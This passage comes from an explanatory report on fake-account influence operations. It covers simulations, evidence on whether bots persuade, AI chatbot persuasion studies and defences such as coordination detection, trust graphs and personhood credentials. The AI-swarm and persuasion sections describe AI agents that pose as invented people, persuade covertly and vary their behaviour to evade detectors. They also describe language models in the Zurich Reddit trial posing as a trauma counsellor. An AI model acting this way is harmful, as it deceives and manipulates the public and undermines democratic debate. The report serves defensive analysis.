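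The original simulation had no separate communities. Cabrera and colleagues put the same simulated people in a network divided into groups. One opinion was less likely to disappear everywhere when there were more small groups and fewer links between them. That might favour a network of many separate servers, such as Mastodon, but only if people mostly talk to others on their own server.

Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, asked a different question, which was how much junk ends up in people's feeds. They started with a real network of 10,006 Twitter accounts from 2017 and added about 500 fake ones. At each step, an account either writes a new message or reshares one of the 15 latest messages in its feed, with equal probability. The chance that it picks a particular message is proportional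 to

appeal × engagement × recency

For a given account, engagement is the number of times the accounts it follows have shared a message. Every message has a quality between 0 and 1, which does not affect whether people share it. Messages from real accounts are mostly good, while those from fake accounts always have a quality of zero. The researchers measured the average quality of what real people saw and compared it with the average in a network without fake accounts.

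| Tactic | Setting | Average quality, compared with no fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining followers | Each real person has a 10% chance of following each fake account | Less than half |
| Flooding | Fake accounts share each message 64 times; 1% chance of following | Less than 70% |
| Irresistible posts | Every fake message has maximum appeal; 1% chance of following | About 70% |
| All three | 10% chance of following | 30% |

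A price per message would restrict flooding, but in this simulation flooding does less harm than gaining followers, which requires hardly any extra messages. The finding agrees with what Toya and colleagues saw on X, where the size of an account's audience mattered but the number of repeats didn't.

The 10% chance of a real person following each fake account is an extreme setting, though. It gives each fake account about 1,000 real followers in a community of 10,000, and the average person follows 50 fake accounts and about 180 real ones. The bridged accounts that CheckFirst found on Bluesky had few followers or none. Even the 1% setting gives each fake account 100 real followers, a little more than the median impostor had in Indicator's check of popular Bluesky accounts.

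Targeting popular accounts did less damage than gaining followers at random, because junk that reaches only a few well-connected people competes with other junk for space in their feeds, and everyone else sees less of it. An operation that wants to reach one particular group might still prefer targeting, since the people in that group see worse information.

The simulation leaves out several things that would change the results. Nobody unfollows or blocks an account, and the platform never removes one. There is no search, so the simulation can't represent an attack like the one in 2011. It also omits the recommended posts from strangers that now fill many feeds, and it doesn't model whether people believe what they see.

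### AI swarms

In January 2026, 22 researchers warned in *Science* about a new kind of operation, the malicious AI swarm. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions in real time. The agents need little human supervision and can work on several platforms at once.

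The article combines existing evidence with forecasts, and its claims about harm to democracy are explicitly conditional.

| | What people have already observed | What the article forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Language models write tailored arguments and have changed firmly held beliefs in laboratory tests | Agents run millions of small experiments and quickly spread whichever message works best |
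| Coordination | Simple bots repeat the same messages on fixed schedules | One operator runs thousands of invented people who respond to events and to each other |
| Elections | Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States | Agents join communities, fake agreement across political divides and discourage chosen groups from voting |
| AI training data | The Pravda network copies articles across hundreds of sites with few human visitors, apparently for the software that collects text for AI models | Models absorb the invented stories when companies retrain them |
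| Harassment | Paid people and simple bots abuse critics | Thousands of agents adapt their abuse to each victim and look like a spontaneous crowd |

The forecast of cheap coordination matters most for the economics, because human supervision makes up most of the cost of an AI-written post. A swarm that needed no supervision could give every invented person a history, friends and a writing style, which until now has required paid staff.

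Spammers took an early step in this direction. Ariyarathne and colleagues studied a botnet of 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts and promoted cryptocurrency scams. The accounts followed each other and reposted each other's messages. Each looked fairly normal by itself, but they behaved so much alike that the group could be detected. The botnet was much less sophisticated than a swarm, whose agents would remember past conversations and change their approach.

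Swarms would be especially hard for coordination detectors to catch, because these detectors look for accounts that behave more alike than independent people would. Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to copy the patterns of real grassroots movements, and they recommend testing detectors against simulated swarms before real ones appear. In the study of shared posting tools, the best detector scored 0.64 against campaigns from 2021 and earlier. The operators of those campaigns had no language models to vary their accounts' behaviour, and many made no attempt to vary it.

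## Whether propaganda bots change what people think

A fake account can post for months without anyone reading it, and people can read it without changing their minds. An account that persuades nobody can still alter a debate, for instance if a journalist quotes it or people begin to suspect each other of being bots. Platforms usually announce only how many accounts they found. DiResta, who spent five years analysing such announcements, warns that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact".

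### Who saw the posts

In 2022, Twitter removed six networks linked to China and Iran, and 84% of their tweets had no likes. That figure may slightly exaggerate how little engagement they got, because the accounts also reposted other people's tweets, and likes on a repost go to the original author. *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (DiResta, Cryst and colleagues, 2022) found one account that reposted more than 300 times a day.

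Posting more didn't bring more attention. Sixteen accounts linked to Iran posted about 3.5% of the tweets but received 1.36 million likes, an average of 55 per tweet. The most successful account, AliciaSmith987, had 24,319 followers. It used the tag of a "follow-back" community, whose members opposed Donald Trump and followed anyone who followed them. A new account can quickly gather an audience in such a group, but nearly all of that audience already agrees with it. Three accounts linked to China posed as Floridians opposed to Senator Marco Rubio, and their best tweet got 78 likes.

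The reach of the 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts that X announced in August 2026 was harder to check. About 200 of them had posted on AI and energy policy. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* treats the accounts as removed, whereas Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) says it was unclear what X would do.

Darren Linvill of Clemson University found some of the posts in an archive that keeps data from suspended accounts. He searched for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*). It refers to the auctions in which a grid operator pays power stations to be available. The search returned 90 posts, all from January, and Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it. X's announcement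 had 3.2 million views within days. Linvill's search would have missed any accounts that never used the hashtag, and some of those may have drawn more engagement.

The accounts probably belonged to the Chinese operation that OpenAI described in June, which used the same hashtag in posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI found no meaningful sign that anyone outside the operation had taken up the posts. It rated a second Chinese campaign, against American tariffs, as Category One, the lowest of six levels on the Breakout Scale, which means the campaign stayed on one platform and didn't spread beyond its own accounts. OpenAI depends on data centres and would gain from portraying their critics as foreign agents, so its finding that the data-centre campaign failed is fairly credible.

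Some foreign accounts find an audience on the same subject. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) describes a Facebook account called "Indiana Life", run from Bangladesh, which had 44,000 followers and repeatedly posted that data centres would harm the state. Such accounts may have no political sponsor and earn money from attention, as the websites in Veles did.

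State campaigns also vary in how well they place their accounts. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how 49,331 tweets about Britain's 2019 election spread from user to user. They counted the ordinary users who got a tweet directly from a coordinated account, and compared that total with the most users the same number of accounts could have reached from the best possible positions. The coordinated accounts had little influence.

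The researchers then simulated how posts might spread through the repost networks around 19 state-backed campaigns. In several, the campaign's accounts spread posts at least as far as the same number of centrally placed accounts. The simulations measure how far the accounts could spread a post among people already discussing the topic, not whether any reader was convinced.

### Russian tweets and American voters

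To measure persuasion, researchers need to know what people saw and what they thought before and after seeing it. Two groups have measured it this way for the Internet Research Agency's accounts on Twitter.

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. The polling company YouGov questioned them in October 2017 and again a month later. Twitter gave the researchers a list of 4,256 Agency accounts, so they could see which respondents had liked, reposted or followed one, or had a friend who mentioned one. About 19% of respondents had some such contact, but it made up only 0.1% of their Twitter activity. Only 44 had their first contact between the two surveys.

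The researchers compared those 44 people with 1,106 others on six outcomes, including how warmly they felt towards the other party, where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative, and how many political accounts they followed. Contact with the Russian accounts had no significant effect on any of the six. A longer comparison, from February 2016 to April 2018, covered 213 people who had interacted with the accounts and also showed no significant effect, but it could use only one question, about ideology.

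The study had only 44 people in one group, too few to detect a small effect. A simple comparison of groups that size has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread). Televised issue advertisements shift Americans' policy views by only about 0.01 standard deviations.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied the 2016 election in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. YouGov surveyed 1,496 Americans in April and late October, and asked after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion posts and reposts made over eight months by the accounts these people followed, and picked out those by known Russian accounts.

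In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. Most respondents had none, and 70% of the Russian posts appeared in the feeds of 1% of respondents, or about fifteen people. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly reached people who already preferred Trump. The posts usually appeared because an ordinary account the respondent followed had reposted them.

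Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between these posts and changes in people's views on eight policy issues, their ideology, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or their votes. They could rule out relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of the 18 outcomes on views and polarisation. The best estimate for votes was a loss of 0.18 percentage points for Trump, with a 90% range from a loss of 1.15 to a gain of 0.78. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, so the range just includes a gain as large as his margin there. But it applies only to Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults.

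Neither study was an experiment. Comparing people with their own earlier answers removes fixed differences between them, but some would have changed their minds anyway. Eady and colleagues also couldn't tell which posts people read. Because a few strong Republicans received most of the Russian posts, the results are weak evidence of how the same posts would have affected undecided voters.

*Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper that did find a change in Twitter users after the Agency's bots contacted them. How often they tweeted and the sentiment of their tweets both changed significantly, but the working paper presents this as a correlation.

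### Why a conversation persuades more than a post

AI chatbots can shift political views much more than this. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025), the largest study so far, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Talking with a model was roughly 40 to 50% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message. Models became more persuasive when they made more factual claims, though the claims also became less accurate.

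Other experiments have found similar effects. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites earlier studies in which attitudes shifted by 10 percentage points or more, and found sizeable effects on political behaviour after conversations averaging seven minutes. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), models are now also more persuasive than expert humans.

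The participants in these experiments had agreed to talk about politics with a chatbot, but people in a disputed trial on Reddit didn't know they were arguing with one. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to post more than a thousand comments in r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Some of the accounts posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators made the trial public in April 2025 and objected that nobody had consented to it. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. Their draft reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did, but others can't properly check this result without a published paper.

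Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to find its own chances to argue with users. They built a chatbot service, paid registered voters to use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

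The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The table compares the results of these studies on a common scale.

| What people encountered | Effect on their views, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Russian accounts on Twitter, late 2017 | None detected, but the main comparison could miss anything below about 0.3 |
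| Russian posts on Twitter, 2016 | None detected; above 0.2 ruled out for nearly all outcomes |
| Chatbot raising basic income in passing for eight weeks | 0.034 |
| Chatbot praising social media to people paid to discuss it | 0.17, falling to 0.10 after three weeks |
| Chatbot openly arguing about basic income, once | 0.36 |

The hidden persuasion failed mainly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. Adding economic news and suggested topics to the service then raised the share to 60%. If the other 40% were unaffected, the effect on those who heard the arguments was about 0.06, still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The social media test shows that a chatbot can persuade people without disclosing that it is trying to, once they are discussing the subject.

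A propaganda bot has a harder task than this chatbot did. The participants trusted the service, told it about themselves and were paid to come back every week, whereas a bot on a social network is a stranger. A persuader in a willing conversation has several minutes of someone's attention and can answer their objections. A post has to compete with everything else in the feed, and people who scroll past it never explain why they disagree.

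The blog Astral Codex Ten makes a similar argument about written propaganda. People can already find more arguments against COVID vaccines than they will ever read, so a million more would hardly change what they see. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps operators write more and translate better but doesn't solve their main problem, distribution.

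If an operator could get 5,000 people to sit through an argument like the one about basic income, a shift of 21 points would put about 1,000 more of them on the operator's side, at least for the moment, and the text would cost almost nothing. But the operator first has to find 5,000 people who want to have that argument. Hackenburg and colleagues noted that it was unclear how many people would keep up such conversations outside a paid survey. Forums like r/changemyview are the most obvious place to look, because people there ask strangers to argue with them.

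### Effects on the debate

Simulations suggest that a few per cent of bots could be enough to make people who disagree keep quiet, but there is less evidence from real people. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, a systematic review, includes an experiment on astroturfing, which means faking widespread support for an opinion. Zerback and colleagues found that pro-Russian comments could change readers' opinions and make them less certain. But the researchers showed participants the comments, so the experiment didn't measure how many people would have noticed them in ordinary use.

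The same review covers work by Thorson, who found that a false claim can still affect people's attitudes after they accept that it is false. If so, removing a post a week later may not undo its effect on people who have already read it.

A fake account can also gain influence through people who have larger audiences. One of the accounts linked to Iran in the 2022 removal, 10Votes81, posed as a progressive campaign group. It had 2,244 followers, and its most popular tweet got 612 likes, reposts and replies. But an NBC station in Washington quoted one of its tweets in a report on a voting-rights event. John Fetterman, then running for the Senate, was among those who thanked it for its support, and a candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on Facebook. An account that probably belonged to the same operation also seems to have helped moderate a political forum on Reddit.

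Candidates mostly sent polite stock replies, and DiResta and colleagues don't show that anyone voted differently. But counting likes would have missed these exchanges. The Chinese operation that OpenAI described in June tried a similar approach. Its operators posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and used ChatGPT to write to a YouTuber, hoping to get a former Chinese police officer to speak about the failures of American policy.

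Influence operations also affect debates when people overestimate how well they work. Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's campaign on Twitter may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded. Doubts about the 2016 result damaged trust in the electoral system, which may have made people more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020.

The argument over data centres followed a similar course in 2026. *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that Senator Tom Cotton asked for an investigation into Chinese influence on public opinion, and that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said places trying to build data centres were "getting bombarded" with foreign propaganda. In June, Linvill told Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) that his team hadn't found much. In Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers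 debate* (2026), Nimmo stressed that the operation had joined an existing debate rather than created one.

Polling supports Nimmo's view. In early August, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points since February and March, according to a University of Pennsylvania survey cited by Axios. The 90 posts that Linvill found all date from January, before that rise. DiResta warns that politicians can use foreign involvement as an excuse to dismiss real opponents, a mistake she says some on the left made with "Russian bots" after 2016.

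This suspicion also harms ordinary users. Astral Codex Ten's author once almost blocked a woman on Facebook because her message looked like spam, but changed his mind when she mentioned that she read his blog. He expects to block more people like her as chatbots improve, since a bot could mention his blog too.

### Why weak results don't stop operators

A study that finds no effect may be too small to detect one. Eady and colleagues estimated that 32 million Americans may have had at least one of the Agency's posts in their feeds. If one in a thousand of them had changed their vote as a result, that would be 32,000 votes, but a survey of 1,496 people would include only about one such voter. Those votes would rarely matter if they were spread across the country, but they could in a single closely fought state.

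Both studies also cover one country and one platform, in a period before operators had capable language models. Facebook estimated that up to 126 million of its users could have seen Russian content over two years. Eady and colleagues did not study hacking, such as the theft and release of politicians' emails. Bail and colleagues couldn't tell whether the Agency had influenced candidates or the media.

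Low reach is partly the result of removing accounts early. In 2022, Business Insider quoted DiResta as saying that such networks stay small and ineffective only as long as platforms and others keep disrupting them. The evidence also comes mostly from detected operations, so it would not include one that built a large audience unnoticed.

Sponsors are even less likely than researchers to learn that a campaign failed. Eady and colleagues needed surveys, 1.2 billion posts and Twitter's own list of fake accounts to conclude that any effect was small. A sponsor usually gets a report from the people it pays, who have reason to exaggerate. Campaigns also cost so little that one account that draws attention, like AliciaSmith987, may seem to justify the expense even if dozens of others are ignored.

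Some operators aren't trying to change many minds. The Chinese operation also set out to insult dissidents abroad, which doesn't take a large audience. OpenAI thinks the posts about data centres were partly a way to test which complaints would catch on.

Exposing a failed campaign can also bring it more attention than it got on its own. X's announcement brought the data centre posts to public attention seven months after they appeared, at no cost to the operator. That publicity may have worked against the operator's aim, because it gave supporters of data centres a reason to call their opponents Chinese bots.

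## Defences that raise other costs

A sponsor can easily afford a tenth of a cent per post or ten cents per account. Followers, a believable past and an editor's trust are harder to buy, because they take months to acquire and an operator can lose them in a day. Schroeder and colleagues don't expect any technical defence to stop manipulation completely, but they think defences should make operations more complicated, more expensive and more likely to be discovered.

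### Removing accounts in groups

An operator can make one fake account look ordinary, but making two hundred look unrelated while they all push the same message is harder. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) therefore looks for groups whose members are more consistent with one another than independent people would be.

*Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) used a typical version of this method. For each account, the researchers made separate lists of the accounts it reposted and the hashtags, links, words and images it used, giving more weight to rare items. In the usual form of this weighting, a hashtag used by five of 49,333 accounts counts about thirteen times as much as one used by half of them. They scored how similar each pair of accounts was, from 0 if their lists had nothing in common to 1 if the lists contained the same items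 in the same proportions.

Many pairs overlap a little by chance, so the researchers kept only the most similar 0.001%. They merged the remaining links into a single network and looked for groups of accounts connected directly or through other accounts. They found eleven groups containing 542 accounts in total, or 1.1% of the 49,333.

A cut-off of this kind always leaves some pairs, even in a debate where nobody is coordinating, and researchers have to decide where to put it. When Pote and colleagues linked apps with similar names, they raised the cut-off until one large cluster broke into small, tight groups, then kept only the top 1% of links. But no cut-off can distinguish a troll factory from a fan club, so somebody still has to look at what the accounts are doing. A platform can also check whether the accounts share devices or internet addresses.

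If the group turns out to be an influence operation, the platform can remove all of it at once, which hurts the operator more than losing accounts one at a time. Suppose an operator has 200 accounts post about football twice a day for six months before using them for politics. At Musser's average of 44 cents for a hired writer, those posts cost about $158 per account, or $32,000 in total, compared with only $20 for the phone verifications.

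AI makes this preparation much cheaper. The football posts would cost about $9,400 if a person reviewed them and as little as $43 if nobody did. But the operator would still lose the six months if the platform removed the group, and a month before an election there would be no time to build another. If the platform removes only one account, the other 199 remain and can help a replacement gain followers.

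The Venezuelans whom Recabarren and colleagues interviewed had a lot to lose from a suspension, since their accounts were almost eight years old on average. One government supporter said his account fell from 8,500 followers to 1,100 after a suspension. It later grew to 12,000, then fell to 9,800 after a second suspension. He suspected that Twitter had also suspended some of his followers, which could happen if members of an operation follow one another and the platform removes many of them.

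Such losses aren't always permanent. Most of the interviewees' accounts gained followers over two months of monitoring. Several people kept a backup account under a similar name so their followers could find them again. This works for people who post under their own names, but an invented person who reappears under a similar name is also easy for investigators to find.

Fear of detection also raised the interviewees' labour costs. Most posted through Twitter's own app or website because they thought Twitter would close accounts that used scheduling tools. One said he posted 20 tweets, waited two hours and posted 20 more. Another logged out after about 20 retweets. Posting less lowered the risk of suspension, but many had to meet a sponsor's quota or earned rewards for activity, and nine of the 19 still averaged more than 60 posts a day.

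Some operators keep going despite large removals. Google's *TAG Bulletin* for the last quarter of 2025 reports that the company removed 3,715 YouTube channels belonging to one China-linked network in October, 105 in November and 6,280 in December. Over the same three months it removed 2,536 channels linked to a Russian consulting firm. If few people watched these channels, the operators lost little when Google removed them. The counts don't distinguish new channels from old ones that Google had only just found.

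Operators can also make their accounts harder to connect. *Beyond Content* (2026) describes influence operations as adaptive, with different accounts playing different roles. A search for similar accounts may find those that repost a message and miss the one that wrote it. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI agents to vary their slang and posting times. On Bluesky, where anyone can download the public stream, an operator could test its accounts against a published detection method before deploying them.

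Systems that detect coordinated accounts can flag ordinary users by mistake, because real campaigners also share slogans and post at the same time. A government could use the same method to find a protest's organisers. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordination, so that mistakes come to light.

Better detection can also be more intrusive. Recabarren and colleagues suggest that Twitter could identify paid Venezuelan posters by checking whether their phones also have the apps of Patria, the state platform that rewards them. That would probably work until the posters used separate phones, but Twitter would have to examine which other apps its users have installed.

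### Limiting reach instead of posting

A network can let everyone post but show strangers' posts to fewer people until others vouch for the poster, for instance by following them. This raises the cost of reaching an audience. Reach seems to matter more than the number of posts, since fake accounts in the simulation by Truong and colleagues did more harm by gaining followers than by flooding the network.

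Search engines and news feeds can limit a site's reach without deleting anything. In the last quarter of 2025, Google stopped 155 web domains linked to Russian operations from appearing in Google News and Discover, its feed of recommended articles. The sites stayed online, but their operators lost a way to reach people who weren't looking for them. Google doesn't report how many readers the sites lost.

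A trust graph is a more systematic way to decide whose posts to show. It maps who follows or vouches for whom, starting from accounts the network has good reason to trust. Suppose each trusted person divides one point equally among the 200 accounts they follow. A thousand fake accounts can all follow one another, but they get no points until a trusted person follows one of them. If the group gets five follows from trusted people, its accounts share 0.025 points. An honest newcomer followed by ten trusted people gets 0.05, twice as much as the whole group.

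Creating more fake accounts doesn't help an attacker, because the accounts have to share the same 0.025 points. This makes a trust graph useful against spam bots, which have little time to build connections. Nearly all the labelled spam on Bluesky is replies, so a user who saw replies only from accounts followed by someone they follow would probably avoid most of it.

Trust scores are vulnerable because real people follow propaganda accounts. A fake account with 100 trusted followers gets half a point, ten times the newcomer's score. Follow-back communities, like the one AliciaSmith987 used, make such followers easy to get. Hijacked accounts start with the trust their owners had earned.

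The Venezuelan accounts would do even better. Nine of the 19 had more than 10,000 followers, and one had 119,038. Recabarren and colleagues ran a bot detector on 100 followers of each account, and on average 72% didn't look like bots, though this figure is rough because the detector makes many mistakes. But most of the interviewees posted under their own identities, so a trust graph would be right to treat them as real people, and it wouldn't show whether somebody was paying them.

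Reach limits also make it harder for honest newcomers to be heard. A rule requiring 100 followers would have restricted more than 95% of Bluesky accounts in late 2024. Requiring a few follows from trusted people is fairer, but someone who joins without knowing anyone would still struggle to get them. Schroeder and colleagues warn that if AI-written posts fill people's feeds, rankings based on fame, follower counts or badges could leave the debate to celebrities and politicians.

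Secret limits also make users suspicious. One Venezuelan opposition supporter told Recabarren and colleagues that 50 people in her group had posted the same tweet and all retweeted each other. Each tweet should have had 50 retweets, but one had fewer than ten and others had between 20 and about 40. She concluded that Twitter was restricting some of them. Some members may not have retweeted everything, but without an explanation from Twitter she couldn't tell whether that or a restriction was the cause.

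Bluesky and Nostr publish who follows whom, so any app on those networks can calculate its own trust graph, and readers who dislike the results can switch to another app. A Mastodon server sees only part of the network, so a trust graph calculated there is less reliable.

### One person, one account

A network could also require each account to belong to a different person. *Personhood credentials* (2024) describes how to do this without revealing anyone's name. A person enrols once with an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that they are real and haven't enrolled before. Their phone then stores a credential. When they join a social network, the phone shows that the credential is valid using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that proves a statement without revealing anything else. The phone can also prove that they haven't used the credential on that network before,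 or have used it fewer times than the network allows.

Issuers have to recognise people who try to enrol twice. Some systems compare iris scans, and one called Humanode scans faces, according to *Personhood Credentials* (2025). *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) describes Proof of Humanity, which relies on its members instead. An applicant uploads a video and finds a member to vouch for them, and others then have a limited time to object that the applicant isn't human or already has an account. Vouching is vulnerable to the attack Douceur described, in which fake members, once admitted, vouch for more fake members.

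Credentials would make accounts much more expensive. In a hypothetical example, an operator rents a real person's credential for $20 and the network removes each account after ten days. The table uses the same volumes as the earlier calculations for phone verification.

| | Accounts needed | Daily cost at 10 cents an account | Daily cost at $20 an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer, 4 million posts a day | 80,000 | $800 | $160,000 |
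| Influence operation, 10,000 posts a day, 50 per account | 200 | $2 | $400 |
| Influence operation, 10,000 posts a day, 2 per account | 5,000 | $50 | $10,000 |

The last operator's hired writers cost $4,400 a day, so its accounts would cost more than twice as much as its writing. The expense would burden an operation that pretends to be a large crowd far more than one that needs a few convincing experts. Removing accounts would also have more effect, since an operator would have to replace each one by finding another person instead of another phone number.

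Operators could adapt by working with real people. Venezuela already rewards its supporters for posting from accounts registered with Patria, and a credential wouldn't stop them. A credential also shows only that a real person enrolled, not whether that person, a paid writer or a language model wrote the posts. And if governments issue the credentials, a government that sponsors propaganda could issue them to citizens who don't exist.

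Schroeder and colleagues list several problems that identity verification can cause for honest users. Millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric scans put users' privacy at risk, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. The researchers suggest letting verified people post anonymously and asking them to verify again periodically, which would make a stolen account less useful. A limit of one account per person also makes a moderator's mistake more harmful, because somebody who loses their account unfairly can't open another.

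ID checks that reveal a person's name to the platform are riskier still. One opposition supporter told Recabarren and colleagues that Venezuela's political police had asked Twitter for information about her account. She said Twitter refused, and that she wouldn't have been around for the interview if it had complied. If Twitter had held a copy of her passport, her safety would have depended on every employee and every government that could access it.

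On an open network, each server or app would decide whether to ask for credentials and which issuers to accept. The network would have no owner, but a few issuers would control who could take part fully. Credentials do less harm to openness if they are optional, for example if readers can choose to see replies only from people who have a credential.

### Bonds that a recipient can claim

A price per message charges friends and spammers alike. Economists have proposed a bond instead, which is a deposit that the sender attaches to a message and gets back unless the recipient claims it. If b is the bond and q is the share of recipients who claim it, the spammer's break-even rule becomes

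r × m > c + q × b

Storm's pharmacy spam earned about $4 per million emails. With a one-cent bond on each email, the spammer would lose all of that if one recipient in 2,500 claimed it. The real share would probably be far higher, because nearly everyone dislikes spam and claiming would take one click. The spammer would also have to put up the money first. Sending 4 million emails a day, with unclaimed bonds returned after a week, would require $280,000 in deposits.

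Honest people would pay very little, because their friends and colleagues would rarely claim the bonds. Someone who wrote thirty messages a day would have about $2 held in bonds at any time.

Bonds work badly against propaganda because sympathetic readers have no reason to claim them. An operator whose bot tells a party's supporters what they already believe gets the money back. Opponents might claim their bonds, but even if all 10,000 recipients claimed a one-cent bond, the operator would lose only $100, about 2% of what hired writers would cost.

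A larger bond would mostly hurt real people who argue with opponents. Suppose each reply carries a $1 bond, which half of the recipients claim. A campaigner who sends 30 replies a day to people who disagree with her would lose $15 a day. An influence operation that sent 10,000 such replies would lose $5,000, which many sponsors but few campaigners could afford. People could also punish an unpopular opinion by claiming every bond attached to it.

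Bonds that recipients can claim are also hard to apply to public posts, which have no particular recipient. If every reader could claim a cent, a post that reached 50,000 people would need a $500 bond. If readers had to share one cent, nobody would bother to claim it. Bonds therefore suit email and private messages between strangers better than public debate. Operators could also run fake accounts that invite messages from strangers and claim the bonds. An open network would also need a payment system that all its servers trust.

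### Suppliers, sponsors and publicity

Governments and companies can go after the businesses that supply accounts instead of judging each account. SIM farms, which hold many SIM cards at once, are an obvious target because so many accounts are registered with a phone number. European police shut one down in October 2025. According to ITPro's *Europol takes down SIM farm network that scammed thousands of victims*, they seized 40,000 active SIM cards, and criminals had used the service to set up almost 50 million fake accounts.

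In December 2023 Microsoft seized the websites of Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam that had created about 750 million fake Microsoft accounts for sale. Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud* reports that sign-up traffic then fell by about 60%. The company and its partners had identified close to the same share of sign-ups as abusive, so most of the abuse seems to have stopped for a time.

The group then launched a new site that sold ways around CAPTCHAs, and Microsoft went to court again the following July to take control of it. Microsoft is assessing its own action, and its figures cover only sign-ups for its own accounts. The case is strong evidence that legal action against a large seller can cut the supply of fake accounts for some months. It is weaker evidence about influence operations, because many of the buyers were ordinary criminals and state operators may have their own equipment.

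Fake accounts can also harm honest customers of the company that issues them. Before Microsoft acted, one business had suffered so many attacks from fake accounts that it refused all new sign-ups from Outlook and Hotmail addresses, including genuine ones.

Platforms can make fake accounts more expensive by checking sign-ups more strictly. Jon Roozenbeek told The Jerusalem Post that stricter vetting might explain why verifications for messaging apps such as WhatsApp cost more. With American phone numbers, 200 accounts would cost about $600 on WhatsApp and $16 on X.

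#### SIM rules

Rules on SIM cards vary by country. India has limited each person to nine mobile connections, or six in some regions. Kapoor (2026) reports in *New SIM rules come into effect that blocks excess mobile connections* that operators have had to block connections above the limit since August, and had until 30 November to introduce real-time checks. Under a limit of nine, a farm with 40,000 Indian SIM cards would need the identities of at least 4,445 people.

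Britain has banned possessing or supplying SIM farms without a legitimate reason. The ban is part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, and it took effect about six months later. It covers devices that can use five or more SIM cards and send texts or make calls in bulk. Some businesses use such devices legitimately, so the Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026) explains to the police and the public what the law allows.

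Police have already found SIM farms with the help of a mobile operator. *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks* (Jackson, 2026) describes how VodafoneThree identified suspicious activity and reported it to investigators, who arrested eight people and recovered more than a million stolen card details. This was a fraud case with no reported connection to propaganda.

The ban is too recent for its effect on prices to have been measured, and measuring it may be difficult. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which reviews the British government's assessments of its own laws, rated the plans for monitoring this ban and three related measures "very weak". Researchers at the University of Cambridge say their price index could help. Critics quoted in The Stack's *UK moves to ban multi card SIM farms again* doubt the ban will achieve much, because many scam calls are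 thought to come from abroad.

Russia's experience partly supports the critics. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers stopped offering verifications with Russian numbers in September 2025. But the University of Cambridge found that sellers operating from Russia still offered numbers from other countries.

A national rule that makes phone numbers scarcer works best on apps such as WhatsApp, where an operator posing as a local needs a local number and would have to pay more for it. The same operator can open an X account with a number from any country where numbers are cheap. X has begun to show where accounts are based, but sellers offer ways around this.

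According to Mobile News' *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators*, the British telecoms regulator told networks in July 2026 to cap how many texts people can send from pay-as-you-go SIM cards. The cap should make mass scam texting harder, but it does little against fake accounts, because a SIM card only has to receive one code to verify an account.

All these rules make life harder for some honest people. Photo ID requirements exclude people without documents, and a register of SIM cards gives the state a list of who owns which number. Dissidents in countries like Venezuela have good reason to fear such a list.

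#### Sponsors

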